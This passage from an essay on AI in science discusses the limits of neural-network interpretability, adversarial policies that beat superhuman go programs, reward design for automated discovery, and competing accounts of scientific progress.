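A researcher who deletes h₃ and h₄ gets outputs of ½ and 0, which still separate the cases perfectly, and concludes that the network checks for "at least one but not both". A colleague who deletes h₁ and h₂ gets the same outputs and concludes that it checks for "one without the other". Each has found a circuit, a part of the network that by itself reproduces the network's behaviour, but each explanation omits half of what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in large networks.

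Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same exactly-one function and found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps such as AND and OR, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

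They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not resolve this ambiguity.

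These counts overstate the disagreement for a scientist who wants to know only which algorithm a network uses, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. The function also has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, and a network that has to predict thousands of protein shapes may also have fewer. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

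Part of the difficulty is that researchers have to decide how to translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. Those models can't do this task, so the match came from the translation.

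This is a good reason to prefer simple translations, such as the linear probe that recovered a rough force of gravity from the planetary network. But networks may not store everything in a form that a linear probe can read, so Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear probes also need a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a linear probe that used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive, and did better than chance. The researchers who studied the planetary network made such a comparison by running a second probe on the raw coordinates.

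### From the model to the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not tell scientists how the world works. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider explanations that researchers produce with a separate method after a model is trained. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its answers the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

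Suppose a gene switches on when exactly one of two proteins is present. In the cell, each protein might activate the gene through its own switch, which the other protein blocks. A network could predict the gene's activity perfectly by a different method, counting the proteins and checking whether both are present. An explanation that described this method would be faithful to the network, but a biologist who took it as a description of the cell would be wrong.

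Oh and Jin also discuss a real case in which researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The saliency maps were therefore faithful, but the markers had nothing to do with disease. They predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

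A misleading feature is harder to detect when it accompanies the disease in all the data researchers can test. The patient's position may be such a feature, since it was related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. More data of the same kind would not reveal the model's mistake. Researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, or a hospital that positions everyone the same way, and they would have to know enough about X-rays to look for such a case.

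Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can together support only a hypothesis about how a phenomenon might work. Such a hypothesis can give scientists objectual understanding of the phenomenon, but not an explanation of why it happens. Even this weaker understanding requires outside evidence, because an explanation alone cannot distinguish lung damage from a marker on the X-ray film.

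The argument shows that an explanation can't establish a mechanism without further evidence, but not that it provides no evidence of one. If a network predicted correctly over an extremely wide range of conditions, it would be more likely to share some structure with the world, as Beisbart allows. Oh and Jin would reply, correctly, that this is a further assumption about the world, but scientists make similar assumptions whenever they infer a mechanism from observations.

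### Hypotheses that experiments can confirm

Defenders of these explanations can reply that a hypothesis doesn't need to come from a faithful explanation if scientists later confirm it. Oh made a similar argument earlier, in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), that an approximate explanation can contribute to knowledge if researchers acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests.

His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who used networks to analyse images of pancreas tissue. The best network relied more on nerves and two lesser-known types of hormone-producing cell than on the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The team measured the distances and found that islets were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes,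 after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. This finding would hold even if the explanations were unfaithful. But it is a statistical association, and only an experiment could show whether fat cells harm the islets.

Likewise, we can accept the differences between men's and women's retinas without trusting a heat map, and the knot theorem without trusting an attribution score. The reply therefore succeeds on the question of justification.

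Faithfulness still affects how many suggestions researchers have to test. They will need about five tests for each discovery if one suggestion in five is right, and about fifty if one in fifty is. Fifty tests may be acceptable when each means measuring blood vessels in existing photographs, but not when each means years of work on a drug target. Faithfulness also affects how much of a discovery can be credited to the trained model. If maps from an untrained network had led to equally good ideas about the retina, the trained network would have contributed nothing. Researchers could check this by testing suggestions from both.

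Scientists can therefore tolerate an unfaithful explanation when they have a quick, independent way to test what it suggests. They need a faithful one when their claim is about the model itself, for example that AlphaZero uses a human chess concept or that a network computes gravity. They also need one to decide where a model is safe to use. If a hospital wrongly believes that a network bases its diagnoses on the lungs, the network may misdiagnose patients before anyone discovers the mistake. Faithfulness also matters more in subjects where nobody can run a decisive experiment, such as galaxy formation, although Oh and Jin's argument means that it will not be enough there.

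### Building interpretable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends building models that people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Oh reports her objection that an explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model. If a model is a short formula or a list of rules, the explanation and the model are the same thing, so the explanation can't misrepresent the model.

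Oh answers that even an interpretable model only approximates the world. William Farr's rule relating cholera to elevation was completely transparent, yet it misled him. Rudin's approach removes one of the two gaps that Oh and Jin describe, but the gap between the model and the world remains.

The accuracy lost by replacing a neural network with a readable model varies a great deal. For aftershocks there was no loss, and for the solar system the extracted formula was more accurate than the network. In both cases the inputs were already meaningful physical quantities and the pattern was simple. Readable models are harder to build for protein sequences, and nobody has one that predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold 2.

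Researchers may not know how much accuracy they would lose by using a simple model until they have trained an opaque one to compare it with. The aftershock network was useful for this comparison. Rudin's advice is therefore a good default where a simple model does nearly as well, but it can't replace the study of networks that no simple model can match.

### How complete an explanation can be

Chris Olah hopes that people will eventually translate whole networks into readable code, but mathematical results give reason to doubt that this will be possible in general. Oh cites proofs that finding a small circuit that explains a network is typically NP-hard or worse, which means that every known method that works in all cases can take unmanageably long on large networks. These proofs concern the hardest cases, and networks that have learned orderly patterns may be easier to explain.

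*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 30 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, universities and other groups. As the title suggests, the people doing this work don't think it is close to finished.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers will never settle on a single explanation of a network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similarly practical approach to networks. It recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, state which questions it should answer, estimate its error, and compare it with explanations of randomised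 networks.

For many scientific purposes, a partial explanation of this kind would be enough. The mathematicians who proved the knot theorem never found out how their network computed the signature. They only needed to know which few of its inputs mattered.

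## Can simulation and reward lead to new theories?

A reinforcement-learning agent that discovered a new law and wrote it down would spare people the work of interpreting a network. To discover a law by trial and error, the agent would have to encounter cases where the current theory fails and receive a higher reward for adopting a better one. Simulators rarely supply such cases, and it is unclear how anyone would calculate the reward.

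### Laws missing from the simulator

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun shifts a little on every trip. Nineteenth-century astronomers could explain most of the shift by the pull of the other planets, but not the last 43 arcseconds per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the remainder in 1915. According to that theory, each orbit adds a rotation, in radians, of

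6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century.

In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, as if c were infinite, and the formula then gives zero. The extra 43 arcseconds therefore never appear in a solar system simulated from Newton's law. An agent could practise in that simulation for a billion simulated years without seeing any sign that the law was wrong, and more computing power wouldn't help.

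The agent could still find unnoticed consequences of Newton's law. In 1993, three centuries after Newton published the law, the physicist Cristopher Moore used a computer to find that three equal masses can follow one another around a figure eight. AlphaTensor's matrix algorithms and AlphaProof's proofs are discoveries of the same sort, and such discoveries may be all an engineer wants.

Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents did not cross the gap from simulation to reality, and they want future agents to learn from real measurements. An agent might read environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. It would also use a "world model" to predict the effects of its actions, and correct the model whenever the predictions were wrong.

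An agent with a telescope would eventually notice its forecasts for Mercury drifting from its observations. But it could remove the error by adding 43 arcseconds per century to the predicted precession of Mercury's orbit, without changing anything else. Its forecasts would then be as good as Einstein's, but it would have no theory of why the correction was needed. The agent would learn from real data that something was wrong, but it would still need a reason to prefer a new theory to a correction like this.

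### Laboratories without people

Experiments are also much slower and more expensive than simulated games. Michael Nielsen told Patel that AlphaFold's success came mainly from collecting data. Biologists spent decades and several billion dollars determining the roughly 180,000 protein structures it depended on, or more than $10,000 per structure.

Self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system chooses experiments and robots carry them out, could reduce the cost of experiments. Djajadikerta wrote in 2026 that they could in principle tie a machine's abstract reasoning to physical results, but that most work in a single experimental domain. A laboratory that mixes and tests alloys may find a stronger one by itself, but it is less likely to find that strength depends on something its instruments don't measure.

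William Farr also had real measurements, but his cholera records had no data on microbes because nobody had looked for them. Djajadikerta points out that germ theory came from people working with microscopes and culture dishes. Silver and Sutton's agents would therefore need some freedom to choose or build their instruments, and that is much harder to automate than choosing the next alloy.

A large system can also stay close to what people already know. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a network called GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures. Djajadikerta says the vast majority were substitutions within known types of structure, such as swapping one element for its neighbour in the periodic table. GNoME predicted stability and did not learn by running experiments, so it is not a direct test of Silver and Sutton's proposal. But an automated laboratory that received a reward for each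 stable new material would also be rewarded for easy substitutions.

### The weakness in go programs

A program can simulate go perfectly because the rules fully define the game. Even so, an agent trained by self-play can fail to learn something important. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues later used to score professionals' moves. They froze KataGo's network and trained an attacker by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

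KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. The attacker won more than 97% of games against a version that examined enough positions to be superhuman, and it still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker played badly enough to lose to amateurs.

In go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring in time and loses all of it. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and three other strong programs.

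KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the repaired versions. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from that attack to the training, and another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Both attackers used variations on the ring. A third attacker found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

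Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker that had not taken part in these rounds won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so extra search is a good defence against some attacks.

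Finally, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's design was to blame by replacing its convolutional network with a transformer, but the new program had the same weakness. They concluded by elimination that self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions, and it can learn a way of judging groups that fails badly for rings.

Wang's attacker was also trained by reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for the method. Given a different aim, it fairly quickly found a weakness that self-play had missed. But after nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo still hadn't learned a general idea about rings that amateurs pick up easily. Nature also doesn't search for the weak points in a scientist's theory as the attacker searched for KataGo's.

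### Short rules that self-play missed

Nobody knows a short theory of perfect play in go, so it may be unfair to expect a program to find one. The game of Nim has such a theory. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn a player takes any number from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To see who is winning, one writes the heap sizes in binary. Heaps of 1, 3 and 5 are

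001

011

101

If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even. In this example the columns contain one, one and three 1s, so the player should take three counters from the heap of five. That leaves 2 (010) and makes every column even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It did well on very small boards but failed with ten or more heaps, and on large boards its network judged positions no better than guessing. Zhou and Riis explain that if one heap is hidden, the other heaps give no clue about who is winning, whereas most of a go board gives a fairly good idea of the whole. A learner that improves gradually therefore gains nothing from learning part of the rule. Self-play makes this worse because a program early in its training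 often loses from winning positions, so many results are misleading about who was winning.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a more mixed pattern in Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Square boards have a simple winning plan. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirrors each of the opponent's moves. The program played correctly in the recorded games on square boards. On 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, for which nobody knows a simple plan, it made at least one mistake in each of 60 games. It did the same in Connect Four.

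Kong and colleagues then added the correct moves from an exact solver to the training. The program now played 60 out of 60 games perfectly on the larger Chomp board and 34 out of 60 on the smaller one, but still none in Connect Four. In science, nobody has such a solver. Neither group had DeepMind's computing power, so a larger training run might do better. But Nim shows that a perfect simulator and an unambiguous reward are not always enough for an agent to learn a law that can be stated in two sentences. Riis said in a statement from Queen Mary University of London that impressive performance does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

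### Rewards that would have favoured the wrong theory

In Nim the reward was at least correct, since a player who knew the rule would win more games. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel doubts that science offers even a correct reward. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a program test, supplies the reward. Some people expect AI to be especially good at science because experiments can check theories. Patel replies that for large theories the check may take centuries and may favour the wrong theory in the meantime.

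Patel's main example is Copernicus, whose sun-centred system of 1543 was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Ptolemy had used the equant, a device that let a planet move at a steady rate as seen from a point away from the centre of its circle. This approximated well the uneven speed of a planet on an ellipse. Copernicus thought heavenly motion had to be perfectly uniform, so he removed the equant and had to add small circles to compensate. On Patel's account, a reward for accuracy or for simplicity would have favoured Ptolemy's system.

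Copernicus's system had one clear advantage over Ptolemy's, which was that it explained why planets sometimes appear to reverse direction in the sky. In his system, this follows from the Earth overtaking them or they overtaking the Earth, while Ptolemy had to add the reversals separately. But Tycho Brahe's later system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, explained them equally well. The ancient objection to a moving Earth was that nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, and Patel notes that nobody measured this shift until 1838.

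He somewhat overstates the delay. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered a different yearly shift, which comes from the Earth's speed relative to that of light and was already strong evidence that the Earth moves. Still, that was nearly two centuries after Copernicus, and most astronomers had accepted the Earth's motion before then.

The discovery of Neptune shows a different problem with rewarding an agent for successful predictions. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury was also straying, so astronomers used the same reasoning to predict a planet inside its orbit, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. A large reward for predicting Neptune would have made an agent more likely to propose another hidden planet, which was the wrong explanation for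 Mercury's orbit.

Failing to find Vulcan would not have settled the matter either. Patel points out that a loyal Newtonian could have blamed the planet's small size, a cloud of dust or faulty instruments, and asked for a better telescope each time. Any of these explanations might have been true, and finding the dust cloud would have counted as a triumph for Newton.

For most of the nineteenth century, better data counted against an idea in chemistry that was largely right. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Most measurements were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was 35.5. Prout's followers suggested that the samples were impure, but purifying them didn't help. Some then suggested that the true unit might be half as large, but better measurements gave 35.46. Scientists realised only in the early twentieth century that chlorine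 is a mixture of two kinds of atom, called isotopes, that chemical methods cannot separate. About three quarters of the atoms have a weight close to 35 and one quarter have a weight close to 37, so the average is close to 35.5.

These examples show that a simple reward can fail, but not how often. Patel chose cases in which the less promising theory later won. Nielsen warned him about this kind of selection, and gave the example of the two Pioneer spacecraft, which in the 1990s were found to be slightly away from their predicted positions. Some people hoped this would lead to a new theory of gravity. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction, which pushed them a little towards the Sun. Nielsen guesses that 99.9% of such anomalies end this way, so an agent that always blamed overlooked details rather than the theory would nearly always be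 right, but it would have missed general relativity.

Experts or another AI model could judge the theories instead. Djajadikerta describes automated "AI scientists" that search the literature, propose ideas, run experiments in code and write papers. The available way to grade their ideas is by agreement with existing science, often through simulated peer review. Copernicus's theory would have scored badly by that measure. Silver and Sutton reject expert judges for this reason, yet their proposal lets users correct the reward over time. A user can tell whether a correction was right when the goal is something like fitness, but a physicist correcting a reward for theories relies on the scientific taste that Patel says nobody can write down.

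### Rewarding compression

A more promising reward is based on the minimum description length principle, which Djajadikerta mentions as a way to formalise simplicity. The best theory is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

L(T) + L(D | T)

L(T) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory. L(D | T) is the number needed to write down the data for somebody who already has the theory, which means writing down the theory's errors. A vague theory is short but leaves large errors, while a theory that memorises the data has no errors but is as long as the data.

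Suppose an astronomer has 1,000 observations of a planet, each rounded to the nearest arcminute (60 arcseconds), and each number in a theory takes 20 bits. A circle needs three numbers (size, speed and starting angle), and an ellipse around the Sun needs six. If no error is larger than 8 arcminutes, each error is one of the 17 whole numbers from −8 to 8, which takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The errors below are invented, but the order of the first two theories follows Patel's account.

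| Theory | Largest error (arcminutes) | Bits for theory | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-centred, 4 circles | 8 | 240 | 4,087 | 4,327 |
| Sun-centred, 5 circles | 10 | 300 | 4,392 | 4,692 |
| Sun-centred, 20 circles | 2 | 1,200 | 2,322 | 3,522 |
| Sun-centred ellipse | 2 | 120 | 2,322 | 2,442 |

Enough circles can approximate an ellipse to any accuracy, so a reward for accuracy alone cannot distinguish the last two theories. A reward for compression distinguishes them easily, but it also ranks the sun-centred system with five circles below the earth-centred one, and those were the two options astronomers had in 1543.

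This matters if the agent improves its theory in small steps, because putting the Sun at the center instead of the Earth initially makes the fit worse, as Patel objected to Nielsen. A search that tried ellipses around the Sun directly, or that looked far enough ahead, would not have this problem. AlphaZero gives up its queen when its search shows that this improves its chances of winning. But AlphaZero can play a game to the end in moments and has played millions, whereas the step from Copernicus to Newton took 144 years and happened once.

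Compression works better when the agent has to describe many kinds of data at once. Newton's law of gravitation covers the planets, falling objects and the tides, so its length L(T) counts only once, while three separate theories would each add their own length. The equation-finding programs that Djajadikerta reviews search only one dataset at a time, so they cannot yet benefit from this.

Compression would also have helped with relativity. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light, and argued that nobody could detect it because objects shrink as they move through it. Djajadikerta notes that his theory and Einstein's at first fitted the data about equally well. L(D | T) was therefore about the same for both, but Einstein's theory was shorter because it didn't need the ether.

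Short theories can be wrong. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was simple and matched what physicists then knew. It could not explain later experiments, so more data would eventually have raised its score, which makes this a problem of timing again. A more basic difficulty is that a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. The table assumes a language in which an ellipse takes six numbers. In a language that has words only for circles, the ellipse would need about as many bits as the 20 circles. With unlimited data the choice of language stops mattering, but people look for new theories when data are scarce. Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, so an agent would also have to approximate it.

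### Rewarding surprise

Another possible reward is for predictions that come true when rival theories said they would not. One could score a theory by

log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability the theory gave to what happened and q is the probability its rival gave. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.001, the score is nearly 10 bits. If both theories expected the same thing, the score is zero.

Copernicus's system would have scored well against Ptolemy's on this measure. It implied that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, and Galileo saw them in 1610. But it would have scored zero against Brahe's system, which implied the same phases. The reward therefore depends on which rivals the agent has thought of. It would also have arrived 67 years after Copernicus published his theory.

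A surprising success can also be luck. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode promoted a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus is n = 0, the Earth is n = 1 and Mars is n = 2. For n = 6, beyond Saturn, the rule gives 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. For n = 3, where no planet was known, it gives 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi discovered the dwarf planet Ceres at that distance. After two such striking successes, an agent that learned from surprise would have put a great deal of trust in the rule. But for n = 7 the rule gives 38.8, and astronomers later found Neptune at 30. Nobody has found a convincing reason why the rule should hold.

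Rewarding surprise would still be better than rewarding accuracy, because a theory that only fits old data would get no reward. It would work best in a field where an agent can make hundreds of independent predictions and test them soon, because the effects of luck would then average out.

### Many agents with different commitments

Patel suggests that we stop looking for a single reward and instead use many AI scientists with different biases, some of which would defend an unpopular theory for decades. Human science already works a little like this. Albert Michelson kept believing in the ether until he died, even though his 1887 experiment with Edward Morley failed to find its expected effect. He was wrong, while Prout's equally stubborn followers were largely right, and Nielsen agrees with Patel that one can't tell such cases apart in advance.

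AI agents may be well suited to developing unfashionable theories, because they have no careers to risk and a laboratory could run a hundred of them for less than it would cost to employ a hundred physicists. But an agent rewarded for defending Newton's theory of gravity would keep inventing dust clouds to explain Mercury's orbit indefinitely. Somebody has to decide when to move computing power from one theory to another, and that decision requires the judgement that assigning agents to rival theories was meant to replace. Assigning them this way does postpone the decision, which is useful while evidence is still arriving.

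It also depends on the agents being really different. The go programs came from several teams but shared a blind spot about rings, and copies of one language model would have even more in common. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million research papers which found that scientists who use AI publish more but collectively cover about 5% less ground. AI appears to draw people towards problems that already have plenty of data. He proposes running populations of AI agents under different conditions, such as small isolated teams and large connected ones, to see which make more conceptual discoveries. One test would be to give them only what physicists knew in 1900 and see which groups arrive at relativity. The agents' training data would have to exclude everything written since, including popular accounts and passing mentions of Einstein.

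### Where the checks are quick

The reward problem is smallest where people have already written exact rules, as they have for formal proofs, matrix algorithms and code. In materials science and chemistry, a laboratory can measure the strength of a sample or the yield of a reaction fairly quickly, and a weather forecast can be checked within days. Reinforcement learning could plausibly make rapid progress on questions like these. But drug trials take years, seismologists have to wait for large earthquakes, climate scientists have to wait for decades of warming, and no one can rerun the history of life.

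Darwin's theory of natural selection would have been especially hard to reward. Patel observes that its support came from a great many facts that fitted together, with no single decisive test like Newton's calculation of the Moon's orbit. The theory also lacked a correct account of inheritance. In the 1860s Darwin wrongly suggested that every cell sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. An automatic check of the whole theory might have rejected it because of this error.

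Even in a field with quick checks, only some questions can be checked quickly. A proof checker can verify a theorem, but not whether a new definition is worth having. Nielsen says that programmers who now build a prototype in three hours instead of three weeks run short of good design ideas, and no test measures whether a design is interesting.

Physics has the same division. Michelson and Morley needed only a short experiment to show that the expected ether wind was missing, but the result ruled out only some theories of the ether. Around 1940, physicists found that muons, short-lived particles created high in the atmosphere, survive long enough to reach the ground because time runs slower for them, as Einstein's theory requires. Nielsen thinks Lorentz, who had died more than a decade earlier, would probably have tried to patch his own theory again. By then, most physicists had long since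 accepted Einstein's theory.

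## Are results that no human understands scientific progress?

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. Nobody can read it, and it does not explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

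The theorem is certain, so it is progress if science progresses by establishing truths. It has no known practical use, and someone who wants to understand Pythagorean triples learns almost nothing from it.

### Truth, problems, control and understanding

Karl Popper held that science progresses as its theories come closer to the truth. The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that progress is instead the accumulation of knowledge, which requires justification as well as truth. He imagined scientists who reach a true theory by a hopeless method, then realize the method was bad and give the theory up. On Popper's view they have gone backwards, although they have only corrected a mistake. Bird also thinks a scientific community can know something that no living person has in mind, such as a result in an old journal whose author and referees have died, as long as anyone who needs it can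 find it. By this standard, a checked proof that nobody has read can be progress.

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan measured scientific progress by the problems solved. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 made a lot of progress on predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but much less on explaining why the chain folds as it does. Biologists had asked both questions for decades, so counting solved problems doesn't settle whether results that no human understands are progress unless we also decide which question mattered.

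In 2014 Heather Douglas argued that philosophers find progress puzzling mainly because they separate pure science from applied science. She thinks that without this separation, progress is easy to recognise as a growing capacity to predict, control and intervene. On this view, a network that forecasts hurricanes better than its predecessors is progress even if no one understands how it works.

Finn Dellsén holds that science progresses when scientists understand more. His example of progress without knowledge is Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, by collisions with molecules. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Dellsén thinks the evidence was too weak for the explanation to count as knowledge, yet it was plainly an advance. A scientist who carefully established an accidental correlation, by contrast, would add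 to knowledge without advancing science. Dellsén says scientists understand more when they grasp how to explain *or predict* more of the world. Neural networks could therefore contribute to progress, but not when scientists can only run the network, because they then haven't grasped how to predict anything.

Newton's law of gravity counts as progress by all of these measures, because it was close to the truth, solved old problems, helped engineers and gave people something to reason with. An opaque model can have some of these merits without the others, so whether it counts as progress can depend on which measure is used.

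### Who pays for science

A practical argument favours Douglas's measure. The public pays for most basic research, and taxpayers want cures, better harvests and storm warnings. A scientist's private insight helps them only if it leads to one of these. Grace Huckins, a journalist who trained as a neuroscientist, says in Stanford's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025) that grant applicants often have to emphasise practical problems, although many scientists would want to know how the world works even if the knowledge were useless.

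Huckins argues that science's two aims, prediction and understanding, were the same for centuries, until big data and AI separated them. According to The Living Library's description, their book *The Prediction Revolution* (2026) discusses AI "oracles" that scientists have used to design drug candidates and to help paralysed people speak again. It raises the question of whether science should still seek to understand the universe if prediction alone can improve lives. A paralysed woman who can talk to her family may not care whether anyone knows how the decoder in her implant works.

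The argument from public money is weaker than it seems. The United States spent about a billion dollars on LIGO, a pair of detectors that first registered gravitational waves in 2015, and nobody expected the waves to be useful. Voters evidently tolerate some spending on curiosity, though it's a small part of the total. Prediction also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Huckins worked in a laboratory that applied machine learning to brain scans, and saw little point in predicting from a scan whether someone has depression, because an interview is cheaper and easier. The predictions also didn't reveal much about how depression works in the brain.

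Huckins's history is also too neat. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists learned only in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, calls the use of something before anyone understands it *Intellectual Debt*, since it brings the benefit forward as a loan does. He warns that with machine learning, society as a whole takes on this debt, and the risks can be profound. One unexplained drug is manageable, but a hospital that combines an opaque diagnosis, an opaque choice of drug and an opaque dose may be unable to tell which of them caused a patient's reaction.

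Huckins fears that scientists will neglect understanding because they no longer need it to achieve many practical benefits. Huckins points out that AlphaFold's predictions can still help with theory, because biologists can use them to test hypotheses about folding instead of working out each structure in a laboratory. But that work still requires someone who wants to test the hypotheses and can get funding.

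### Krenn's view of physics

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, rejects any such trade-off in his own field. Newsroom America, summarising an excerpt from Huckins's book, reports that Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because, in his view, the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

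In 2016 Krenn and his colleagues published Melvin, a program that combines virtual crystals, mirrors and other parts into experiments that produce a chosen quantum state. One of its designs worked, but Krenn could not at first see why. He eventually recognised in it an arrangement of crystals that physicists had devised in the early 1990s, and his group developed the idea further. People could use the physics elsewhere only because somebody wanted to understand a design that already worked.

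Krenn's description fits fundamental physics better than most science. Engineers design aircraft with rules of thumb for turbulence, and oncologists have no first principles to start from. Even physicists accept measured constants that they cannot derive. Krenn's view therefore describes well what physicists want, but it is a poor general test of progress unless everyone else should want the same. Google DeepMind's Been Kim, who led the attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, gives a more personal reason: she has young children and wants them to become experts in something and still have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

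### Thurston on proof

The question is simpler in mathematics, because a proof checker can establish that a result is true without anyone having to trust the system that found it. If mathematicians want only true results, they have no reason to care where those results come from.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the right question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of the answer. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Thurston attributed the resulting controversy less to doubts about the proof's correctness than to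 a continuing desire to understand why the theorem was true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check in full, which resolved the doubts about correctness but did not provide the understanding that mathematicians wanted.

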